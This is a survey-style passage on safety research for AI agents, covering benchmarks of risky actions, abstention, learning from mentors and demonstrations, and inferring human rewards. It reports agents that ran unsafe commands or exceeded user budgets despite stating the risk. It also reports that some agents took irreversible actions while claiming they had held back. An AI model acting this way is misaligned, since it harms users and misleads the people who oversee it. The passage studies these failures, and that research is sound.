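Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar gap when they tested language models on 328 risky situations in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. The models recognised the danger more than 98 percent of the time from a short description, and 60.3 to 88.4 percent of the time from the full record of an agent's actions. When they had to act in the same situations themselves, they behaved completely safely in only 4.8 to 25.6 percent of cases.

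These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Every situation was risky, so a model that labeled everything dangerous would have scored 100 percent on the first two tests. The researchers also took the situations from runs in which agents had already done something risky, which made a low score for safe action likely.

The results of the proposed remedy are stronger evidence that the models had the knowledge. A second copy of the same model read a simplified description of what the agent had done, checked each proposed action, and sent back objections. On average across eight models, this raised the share of completely safe behaviour from 14 to 69 percent. Safety guidelines in the agent's instructions raised it to 45 percent. The second copy had the same training as the agent, so it could not have added any knowledge of chemistry or any values that the agent lacked.

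In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three open-weight models. They gave each model a workplace task and a policy, and asked it either to judge a forbidden action or to choose what to do next. They trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal activity while it was judging, then applied the classifier while it was choosing. At best, the classifier could tell a permitted action from a forbidden one in 76 to 88 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so information about the verdict was still present when the model chose.

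The researchers then altered the models' internal activity in the way that most strongly pushed their verdict towards "block". At the standard strength, this shifted the models' preference between actions only 1.0 to 3.6 percent as much as an alteration aimed directly at the action. In one of the three models, however, the later action shifted strongly when the written verdict itself changed from "allow" to "block". This fits *SEAM*, in which DeepSeek usually stopped if it had just answered "stop". An explicit verdict immediately before the action may influence it in a way that an unstated one does not.

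Some apparent failures to act on knowledge may instead be ignorance of the reward. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2025) describes a model that was asked to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk. It wrote that this was unsafe and unrealistic, but decided to go ahead because the user had requested it. That model may have overestimated how much the user valued obedience compared with a working computer, and a warning about the reward could correct this. Another model, o4-mini, wrote that a command would let anyone read and change the user's files, recommended a safer one, and then ran the unsafe command. It gave no reason for preferring the unsafe command, so a mistaken belief about the user's wishes is a less convincing explanation.

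Misplaced obedience doesn't explain most of the harm in *SEAM* either. If the agents had thought a request outweighed any danger, they would also have made the booking when the user stated the danger and still asked for it. Misplaced obedience does fit the budget tests. Even when the user had stated the limit, DeepSeek exceeded it in 38.5 percent of runs with thinking, and in most of those runs its final message mentioned the limit.

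Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) found in *AURA-Eval* that agents struggle most when the only safe choice is not to do what the user asked. They stopped recorded tasks at a dangerous moment and had 20 models write the next thought and action. The leading proprietary models acted unsafely in 5.4 to 7.4 percent of cases when there was a safe way to fulfil the request, and in 26.8 to 40.0 percent when there wasn't. Models that recognised a risk in their reasoning were more likely to act safely, but some still took the unsafe action.

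### Knowing when to stop

An agent *abstains* when it refuses or asks a question instead of taking a critical action. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and abstain from the other. The best model handled both correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. On average, the models completed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have completed and abstained from 59.1 percent of the others.

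In some of the tasks, the agent could find the reason to abstain only by starting the work. In 74 percent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen the reason and continued. It may not have understood what it saw, so this figure is an upper limit on how often agents knowingly ignored a reason to abstain. In the other 26 percent, the agent had not seen the reason and needed to look harder.

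In 2.6 percent of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent took the critical action and also claimed to have held back. Seven models, for instance, cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Noticing the contradiction then was of little use, because the cancellation was irreversible. The models were no more likely to abstain when the task involved changing something than when it only involved writing a report.

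General reminders help less than specific warnings. In *SEAM*, an instruction to check the current and earlier screens for dangers before each action reduced DeepSeek's harmful bookings from 77.6 to 55.5 percent without thinking and from 50.0 to 28.3 percent with thinking. Stating the danger reduced them to 7.4 and 2.1 percent. But people can only warn about dangers they know of, so specific warnings have the same limit as blocking.

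A designer can tell an agent when to quit without knowing the particular danger. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents that they must quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Across 12 models, this raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Telling agents only that they were allowed to quit raised safety by 0.17. The effect varied widely between models: Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, and it quit 72 percent of the tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became no safer.

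This kind of instruction tells the agent what to do when it is uncertain, without giving it any facts or values. It can therefore help with either kind of ignorance, as long as the agent notices that it doesn't know something. It would not help Robot A, which is certain that it never slips.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that training makes agents reluctant to stop. Human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task, and reinforcement learning on their ratings rewards agents for carrying on. Many benchmarks have the same effect, because an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked it, while an agent that stops to ask may score nothing. If this is right, developers could reward justified pauses during training, provided they also penalise needless ones.

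Training can evidently change this behaviour for better or worse. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models correctly abstained more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also propose a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect. The program pauses the agent if a required detail is missing, if the agent cannot confirm the current state, or if nobody has authorised a high-impact step. It then has the agent ask the user, make one further check or hand the task over. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, such checks stopped 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions and left 75 to 92 percent of the authorised scenarios usable.

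## Demonstrations and asking a mentor

A person who rinses a sink before descaling it shows a robot what to do without mentioning chlorine or poisoning. How much the robot can learn from this depends on what it already knows. If it can predict that descaling an unrinsed sink would release the gas, it can work out that the person was avoiding it and that poisoning must be bad. If it knows that poisoning is bad but knows no chemistry, it can improve its world model by recording what followed each action.

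Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng studied these two cases. In 2004, they gave a program the dynamics and had it learn about the reward from demonstrations. In 2005, they gave a program the reward and had it learn the dynamics.

### Learning what a driver values

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward function for highway driving is hard to write because a driver balances speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and much else. They could drive, but they did not believe they could give each of these the right weight.

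Their method instead infers the reward from behaviour, an approach called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It assumes that engineers can list all the *features* that might matter, such as whether the car has just hit another one and which lane it is in, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. The method also needs to compute the best policy for any weights it tries, so the agent must already know the dynamics.

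For any policy, the agent can add up how much of each feature the policy produces, discounting later steps. The policy's value is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same value whatever the weights are. An agent that matches the driver's totals performs as well as the driver by the driver's own standards, even if it never learns the weights.

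The program searches for such a policy by repeating two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, and then it computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when this margin is close to zero. The squares of the weights must sum to at most 1, since otherwise the program could increase the margin without limit.

Suppose a robot that knows the chemistry watches a person rinse first. Its features are clean sinks and poisonings. With γ at 0.99, the person's totals are 0.99 clean sinks and no poisonings. The robot's first policy is to pour straight away, which gives totals of 1 and 0.3. Both of the person's totals are lower, so the weights that favour the person most are −0.03 for a clean sink and −1.00 for a poisoning. The best policy under these weights is to leave the sink alone. The program then looks for weights under which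 the person beats both pouring and doing nothing, and finds 0.29 for a clean sink and −0.96 for a poisoning. The best policy is now to rinse first, as the person did, so the program stops.

The robot acts correctly but has the wrong reward. It treats a poisoning as 3.3 times as bad as a clean sink is good, when the true figure is 100. In another house, the water might be off, so the robot can only pour the bleach or leave the sink dirty. If the bleach is so dilute that pouring it poisons someone only 5 percent of the time, then pouring is worth 0.29 − 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.24 under the robot's weights, so it pours. The true value of pouring is 10 − 50 = −40.

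Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the true reward. They guarantee only that the agent will perform about as well as the expert, and the proof compares the two under the same dynamics. The number of demonstrations required depends on the number of features, not the number of states. With the 15 features of their driving simulator, the guarantee requires about 19,000 demonstrations to ensure, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent's value falls short of the expert's by no more than 10 percent of the largest possible value.

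In practice, two minutes of driving were enough for the program to imitate each of the five styles that one of the researchers demonstrated. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers inspected the resulting policies and chose one for each style. When the style was to hit as many cars as possible, the program gave collisions a positive weight and crashed slightly more often than the demonstrator had.

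### Learning to fly without exploring

The second paper, *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005), opens with the example of a helicopter. The well-known E³ algorithm learns the dynamics by steering the agent towards whatever its model predicts badly. For a helicopter, that includes manoeuvres that end in a crash.

Abbeel and Ng replace this exploration with a demonstration. A teacher flies the helicopter, and the program fits a model of the dynamics to the recording. The program then computes the best policy for that model, using a reward function the engineers supplied, and tries the policy on the real helicopter. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the program stops. Otherwise it adds the flight to its data, refits the model and tries again.

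The proof that this works has two parts. First, the teacher's flights make the model accurate wherever the teacher usually goes, so the model always gives roughly the right value for the teacher's policy. Second, the program picks a policy only if the model estimates its value to be at least about as high as that of the teacher's. If that policy then does much worse than the teacher's, the model must have been wrong about some situation the policy led to. The flight provides data on that situation, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

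For a task with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps worth at most 1 point each, the proof allows nearly 8 trillion failed policies before the program comes within 1 point of the teacher with 95 percent confidence. A real program would need far fewer, but a single failure can destroy a helicopter.

The same gap exists for a robot that has only watched people rinse the sink between using acid and bleach. It has no data on what happens when the two mix, so its model may not predict the chlorine gas, and it may try pouring one onto the other without rinsing. The theorem guarantees that the robot will eventually match the person, but someone could be poisoned before then.

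Abbeel and Ng base their case for safety on experience. A policy designed to perform well tends to be gentler than one designed to explore, and none of the dozens they had flown deliberately jerked the helicopter about. This argument is reasonable for helicopters, where the model usually predicts bad results from violent manoeuvres too, but it is weaker where the dangerous action looks like a shortcut.

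### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use a simple problem to show why an agent needs some kind of help. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, where it earns 1 point per step forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns nothing forever. The agent cannot tell beforehand which action is which.

Suppose the agent acts for 1,000 steps and chooses the left-hand action with probability p. It has no evidence about which world it is in, so p is the same whether left leads to Heaven or to Hell. A wrong choice loses it 999 points, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × 999 if left is Heaven and p × 999 if left is Hell. These add up to 999, so in at least one world the agent loses 499.5 points or more on average. No learning algorithm can do better, because the only experience that would help comes after the irreversible step. The agent could avoid Hell by refusing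 to choose, but then it would never reach Heaven.

Either kind of ignorance can create this problem. The agent may know that the red room is good and the blue room is bad, but not which door leads to which. Or it may know where both doors lead, but not which room is good. In both cases, it can't tell which door to choose. A person could resolve either case by walking through the right door, but labeling a picture of the two rooms would resolve only the second.

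Some researchers avoid the problem by judging the agent only on what it does from its current position. By this standard, an agent in Hell acts perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that meeting even this lenient standard is dangerous. The result applies to agents that are guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment that a computer could simulate. Unless the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent will eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer reach any situation in which it could destroy itself.

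This follows because the agent can never rule out that trying some action once more would bring maximal reward from then on, so it has to keep trying every action to keep its guarantee. If one action has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and was bothered that he could never find out.

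### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues argued that high-stakes AI systems should have a designated supervisor they can ask for help. Their 2025 paper proves that an agent with such a mentor can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor while asking less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable.

At each step, a program predicts what the mentor would do. The agent then searches its record of earlier questions for the most similar state in which the mentor took that action. If it finds one that is similar enough, it takes the predicted action. If not, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor shows it and stores the answer. On a random sample of steps, the agent also finds out what the mentor would have done and uses this to improve the predictions.

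The agent asks its mentor when a situation is unfamiliar, whether or not it is in doubt. Even Robot A, which is wrongly certain, has to ask the first time it carries hot oil, because it has no record of a similar case.

The agent never sees a reward and builds no model of the dynamics. It relies instead on an assumption called *local generalization*, under which using the mentor's answer from one state in another raises the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. If L is 0.2 and the states are 0.05 apart, the chance rises by at most 1 percentage point.

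This requires a measure of distance that reflects danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. They usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place them far apart. The agent needs correct distances, though it need not know L or understand the measure. A sink of bleach and a sink of water may look almost identical to a camera, so an agent familiar with water that judged distance by appearance would treat the bleach as familiar too.

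Regret here is measured against the mentor. Both start in the same state, and each lives with the results of its own actions. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret over T steps is T − 1. The theorem says that, apart from constants and logarithms, the regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is less than 1, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both shrink towards zero.

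The proof links four problems by three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to the next. With n = 1 and 100 million steps, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, it goes as follows:

- The first problem is to predict the mentor's action when the mentor reveals it after every step, and known algorithms make few mistakes at this. The first reduction has the agent ask on only 1 percent of steps, which raises the number of mistakes to about 100.
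- The second reduction adds the rule about unfamiliar states. The agent now acts on a mistaken guess only where the mentor took the same action in a state within 0.0001 of the present one, so each mistake adds about 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe. A hundred of them add about 0.01.
- The third reduction turns safety into reward. Ending up in worse states than the mentor can cost the agent at most the whole run, so a 0.01 difference costs at most about 1 percent of the available reward.

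The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent will be only slightly more likely than its mentor to cause a catastrophe, provided that the run is long and n is small, but it does not rule catastrophes out. The next table shows what happens when n grows.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 percent | 10⁸ |
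| 10 | 53 percent | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93 percent | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The agent must ask more questions as the number of dimensions in its state grows, because it needs an answer near every state it might meet. At intervals of a tenth, ten answers can cover a line of length one, but a square takes a hundred and a ten-dimensional cube takes ten billion. A household robot's state has far more than ten dimensions, so under this bound it might ask for help at almost every time step. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest starting with recorded demonstrations to reduce the number of questions. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's.

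### Doing better than the mentor

An agent that only predicts its mentor cannot tell when it could do better. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent more information by letting it know the reward function and start with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is correct. Each hypothesis describes the environment's dynamics and how an advisor behaves. The agent can delegate any action to this advisor.

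The advisor does not need to be an expert. It must never enter a *trap*, a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can earn, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks every remaining hypothesis. If the advisor would never take that action in the current state under at least one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. After each step, the agent updates the probabilities and deletes hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

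Suppose a robot at the sink has two hypotheses. Under the first, acid and bleach release chlorine and the advisor always rinses. Under the second, they do not react and the advisor rinses only half the time. If the robot picks the second, it prefers to pour without rinsing. But under the first hypothesis the advisor would never do that, so the robot delegates and the advisor rinses. After ten such rinses, the odds of the second hypothesis against the first have fallen by a factor of about 1,000, so the robot has learned about the chemistry from the advisor's habits without anyone releasing the gas.

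The agent can also surpass the advisor. If the advisor chooses at random among three safe ways of cleaning, a robot can learn what each does and always use the best one. Delegating every action would be just as safe but would earn no more reward than the advisor does.

As the agent's horizon grows, the limit on its regret as a share of the available reward shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of 1 − γ. The agent therefore has to plan 16 times as far ahead to halve that limit. Doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples it. The number of states does not appear in the limit, because the list of hypotheses already contains everything the agent might need to learn. But the guarantee depends on that list, so it no longer holds if chlorine is missing from every hypothesis. It also fails if the agent has the wrong reward function.

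Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen and his co-authors, starts by giving some probability to every environment a computer could simulate, rather than to a short list of them. It explores only by letting a mentor act. The more it expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to defer. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid, where some squares held rewards and others held traps that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. On average over 20 runs, it earned more than the mentor or any of three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Only the exploration is safe, though. When Mentee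 acts for itself, it maximizes its expected reward, and the researchers warn that a false generalization could still lead to its destruction.

### Treating new events as disasters

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses Mentee's remaining weakness. It describes an agent that keeps only its most probable world models, enough of them to account for a set share of its belief, such as 95 percent. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. It tends to defer to its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst-case result, and it always defers when every option has a worst case of zero.

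Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause any given event unless its mentor has already caused it, as long as the event is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The engineers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof relies on a twin of the true world model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever after. Until the event occurs, no data can favor the true model over the twin. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the twin among the models it considers, the worst case for causing the event is zero reward from then on, so the agent either chooses something else or asks the mentor.

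These models predict observations and rewards together, so we don't have to specify which kind of ignorance the twin guards against. The risk of mixing acid and bleach could be that it does some unknown damage, or that a familiar-looking result is worthless. In either case, the agent avoids being the first to mix them.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose it initially gives the true model a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the twin a hundredth of that. To be 99 percent sure of not causing the event, it would have to keep models covering 99.99999 percent of its belief. Watching the mentor first would help by raising the probability of the true model. An agent this cautious would also leave many harmless new things to its mentor, such as using a new sponge for the first time. The full calculation is intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

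A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time, because the mentor has chosen both many times.

### What a demonstrated action leaves out

If a mentor carries hot oil by the long route, all four kitchen robots can stay safe by doing the same, whatever they are ignorant of. But a robot that trusts the mentor's knowledge and intentions can infer little about the reason for the long route, only that the chance of a slip times the harm of a spill is above the threshold of 2.

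How useful that is depends on what the robot already knows. Robot A knows how bad a spill is, so it can infer that it slips more than 0.2 percent of the time. Robot B knows how often it slips, so it can infer that a spill does more than 40 points of harm. Robot D is wrong about both, so it cannot tell whether the danger is a frequent mishap or a rare disaster. This is why Abbeel and Ng could use demonstrations to learn either the dynamics or the reward only by supplying the other.

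A robot that only copies the mentor's route will choose badly when the dynamics change. If someone waxes the floor of the long route and the robot now slips there 20 percent of the time, that route is worth 8 − 200 = −192, much worse than the −40 of the short one. Copying also fails when the stakes change. If a spill of cold water does only 10 points of harm, the mentor will rightly carry water by the short route, but a robot that copies this when carrying hot oil will put people at risk.

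What a robot can reuse in a new situation depends on what it has stored. It can reuse a learned reward when the dynamics change, but only as far as the reward is correct, and it can be far off, as with the robot that rated poisoning 3.3 times as important as a clean sink. A learned model of the dynamics is still useful when the goal changes, but only in the parts of the world that the teacher or the robot has visited. Stored answers from a mentor can't be reused after either change. The agent of Plaut and colleagues will ask again if the new situation looks different enough, but a waxed floor may look too much like an unwaxed one for the agent to ask.

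A 2004 experiment by Abbeel and Ng suggests that learning a reward is worth the effort. In a 128-by-128 grid, they compared their method with a program that copied the expert's action wherever one had been demonstrated and otherwise moved at random. The program that learned a reward came close to the expert's score after far fewer demonstrations, because it could work out what to do on squares the expert had never visited. However, it had an exact model of the dynamics, which a robot in a real house would not have.

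### When the mentor is ignorant too

The first crash in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter project happened while a person was flying. The pilot was testing the helicopter's limits by moving the sticks to their extremes, and the strain broke the rotor head in mid-air. The pilot surely knew that a crash was bad, so the cause was ignorance of the dynamics.

None of the theorems solves this problem. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so if the mentor walks into Hell and the agent follows, the regret is zero. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not cover events that the mentor causes. A mentor who has never heard of chlorine and never rinses sinks would teach all these agents to pour.

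Still, a mentor need not know as much as a person who blocks actions. Cohen and colleagues observe that people may avoid a very dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they would not recognise it as dangerous. For example, a cleaner who knows no chemistry may rinse every sink out of habit. This cleaner would see no reason to block a robot reaching for the descaler, but if the robot asked what to do, the cleaner would rinse. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking where people can recognise the danger in time, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

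Habit protects people only in familiar situations, and a robot may ask for help in an unfamiliar one. If it asks the cleaner for help after pouring the descaler, the cleaner has no routine for dealing with a sink that is giving off gas.

A mentor's mistakes also have different effects depending on whether the agent is learning the dynamics or the reward. An agent learning dynamics can still use a bad demonstration, because it accurately records what happened. Abbeel and Ng note that even purely bad demonstrations would be enough for their 2005 theorem, if they pass through the parts of the world that a good policy would use. The recording of the broken rotor could teach a program which movements to avoid, because the program's reward already penalizes crashes. An agent learning the reward treats the demonstration as evidence of what the person wants. If a cleaner poured acid onto bleach out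 of ignorance, the 2004 program would infer that the cleaner does not mind poisoning people, unless it could also account for the cleaner having expected a different result.

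## Inferring what people want when they may misunderstand the world

A robot that watches a cleaner pour acid onto bleach cannot tell from the movement whether the cleaner is callous or doesn't know that the mixture gives off toxic gas. People's choices depend on what they want and on what they think will happen, so the choices alone may not show which of the two explains them. This is an *identification problem*, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind will not show which is right.

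Ana and Ben each send a robot across the kitchen with a pan of hot oil. Ana believes the robot slips on the short route with probability 0.05 and a spill does 1,000 points of harm. Ben believes it slips with probability 0.5 and a spill does 100 points of harm. Both expect 50 points of harm from the short route, so both value it at −40 and choose the long one, which is worth 8. If the long route were closed, both would give up as many as 50 points for a lid that made spills impossible, and as many as 25 for rubber feet that halved the chance of slipping.

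Their choices differ only when something fixes the chance or the harm separately:

| Situation | Harm Ana expects | Ana's choice | Harm Ben expects | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot oil, usual floor | 50 | long route | 50 | long route |
| Cold water, usual floor (both put a spill at 10 points) | 0.5 | short route | 5 | long route |
| Hot oil, new floor (both know that the chance of a slip is 0.01) | 10 | long route | 1 | short route |
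| A spill of oil that is certain unless someone pays 500 points | 1,000 | pays | 100 | refuses |

A robot that only carries oil across the usual floor can satisfy both people by copying either one. Once the floor or the cargo changes, it needs to identify which person it is working for.

### Beliefs and values that trade off exactly

Decision theorists know a general form of this problem. The expected value of an act is a sum over every state s that the world might be in, and each term is the probability p(s) times the value u(s) of the act's result in that state. Let q be any other set of beliefs that gives some probability to every state that p allows. Then

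Σ p(s) × u(s) = Σ q(s) × [ p(s) / q(s) ] × u(s)

The right-hand side is the expected value for a person who holds beliefs q and multiplies every value in state s by p(s)/q(s). This person ranks all acts the same way the first person does.

Ana's choices, for instance, also fit someone who thinks the robot has a 50% chance of slipping on the short route. That person would multiply every value by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 if the robot is going to slip there and by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 if it isn't. The short route is then worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × 19 = −40 and the long one 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 15.2 = 8, as before. Oddly, this person counts the same 8 points as 0.8 in one case and 15.2 in the other, which economists call *state-dependent utility*.

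An observer could rule such people out by requiring the same outcome to have the same value in every state, but would still have to decide what counts as the same outcome, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities*. Their example uses two currencies. Suppose that a dollar will buy either one euro or two tomorrow, and that a trader will pay the same for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first rate occurs as for one that pays a dollar if the second does. An observer who treats dollars as constant in value will conclude that the trader thinks the two rates equally likely. If the tickets pay a euro instead, the trader will pay twice as much for the first, because a euro is worth a dollar at the first rate and half a dollar at the second. An observer who treats euros as constant in value will therefore conclude that the trader thinks the first rate twice as likely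 as the second.

Values can depend on the state of the world when one possible state is a disaster. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, analyses a case that the economist Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to the statistician Leonard Savage. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon and his wife wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. If he thinks success and failure are equally likely but would enjoy money only half as much without her, he will bet as if success were twice as likely as failure. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he will stake nothing on failure, and the theorist will conclude that he thinks failure is impossible.

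Sometimes the theorist can tell from the bets that something is wrong. If the loss would make Mr Smith more cautious with money, he might prefer a bet on some outcome with a 10 percent chance to a bet on failure when the prize is 100, but prefer the bet on failure when the prize is 9. No fixed set of beliefs explains both choices. But if the loss would make money worth half as much, or nothing, his bets are consistent, and the theorist can't tell from them that the inferred belief is false. This is a problem for anyone studying catastrophes, because they are the events most likely to change what everything else is worth.

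Ana, Ben and Mr Smith all choose sensibly given their beliefs. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) drops that assumption. It shows that the same behaviour fits a perfectly rational person with one reward function, a person with the opposite reward function who always makes the worst choice, and many other pairings of a reward function with a way of choosing. Picking the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the true one. Anyone who infers what people want from their behaviour therefore has to assume something about how people choose.

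### A trial with slippery ground

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that false beliefs about the dynamics would distort people's feedback to a learning agent. In 2026, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*).

The participants helped a cartoon elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes in it. They were randomly given a grid drawn as either dry grass or ice. A message, also chosen at random, then told them either that the ground was stable and cliff edges completely safe, or that the ground was extremely slippery and the elf could fall off an edge. The goal was always to reach the cookie and avoid the holes. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't find out whether the message was true.

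Each person rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback in random order. They chose the better of two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and stopped the elf partway by placing obstacles, similar to using an off-switch. The researchers measured how close each resulting route was to the best routes for slippery and for stable ground.

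They then used a *mediation analysis*, which separates the part of the message's effect that comes through people's beliefs about slipping from the rest. On grass, people who read that the ground was safe rated a slip 1.33 standard deviations less likely than people who read that it was slippery. Each standard deviation of difference in belief was associated with a shift of 0.45 standard deviations in feedback. The effect through beliefs is the product of the two, 0.59 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.92. On ice it was 0.33, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.55.

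The messages also affected feedback directly, by 0.48 standard deviations on grass and 0.66 on ice, so the measured beliefs account for 56 percent of the total effect on grass and 33 percent on ice. The rest may come partly from beliefs too, since one rating on a five-point scale is a crude measure of what someone expects. But the messages opened with "Relax" and "BE CAREFUL!", which sound more like advice than fact, so some people may have just followed instructions. The researchers also could not assign people's beliefs at random, so the link between belief and feedback is a correlation, though they adjusted it for each person's earlier rating and first plan.

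The results did not differ significantly between comparisons, corrections and the off-switch. The trial had only about a hundred people per background, so small differences could have gone undetected, but the results give no reason to think that another kind of feedback would solve the problem.

The participants were 20 years old on average, and 97 percent had ties to Arizona State University. The messages contrasted complete safety with great danger, whereas people's own misconceptions about a real robot may be subtler. Shaheen and colleagues also didn't train an agent on the answers. They showed that beliefs can shift feedback considerably, but not how often this would lead a robot to learn the wrong reward.

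### False fear and false confidence

Suppose a person takes four extra steps to stay away from an edge because they wrongly think the ground is slippery. A program that correctly models the ground as stable, and models the person as knowing this, must attribute the detour to something else, and may infer that the person likes long walks or dislikes edges. Shaheen and colleagues warn of this mistake, citing 2020 work in which Ze Gong and Yu Zhang showed that ignoring false beliefs can lead a program to infer the opposite of what people prefer.

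A robot that mistakes a false fear for a preference will usually just waste time, but mistaking false confidence for a preference is more dangerous. Suppose the ground is slippery, so a step beside a hole ends in a fall one time in three, but the person thinks it is stable and walks past one hole to save four steps. The trial's scoring deducts 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. A program that assumes the person knew the risk will calculate that they accepted a one-in-three chance of falling to save 4 points, so they must consider a fall less bad than losing 12 points. If it plans with that figure, it will send the elf past a hole whenever this saves four steps.

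People might correct their beliefs by watching the robot succeed or fail. But as Shaheen and colleagues note, someone afraid of a safe route may never let the robot try it, and people often hold on to their beliefs about risk despite contrary evidence.

### Estimating the reward and the beliefs together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to learn three things from demonstrations: the person's reward function, the person's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. Their method searches for the combination that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Each recorded step contributes

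log π(a | s) + log T(s′ | s, a)

The first term is the log of the probability that the person takes action a in state s, which depends on their reward and their beliefs. The method assumes that people usually take the action with the highest Q-value. The second term is the log of the probability that the action then leads to s′, which depends on the real dynamics.

This lets a program learn about actions that nobody took. If people keep walking round a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross. Herman and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated map, where a walker moved in the intended direction 80 percent of the time on open ground and 30 percent of the time in forest. With few demonstrations, their method estimated the dynamics more accurately than a program that only counted the results of observed moves. It also predicted behaviour better on a second map.

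However, they assumed in these tests that the demonstrator's beliefs were correct, so the method had to find only one set of dynamics. They also let the reward depend on only two features, the brightness of the map and whether the walker had reached the goal. If the reward could also depend on the forest itself, dislike of the forest could explain why people avoided it, and the program would face the same ambiguity as with Ana and Ben.

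Economists face this problem when they infer people's preferences from what they buy or how they travel. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that there are far more unknowns than behaviour alone can determine. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, a complete description of someone's behaviour contains 20 independent numbers, while by the paper's count the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it contain 321.

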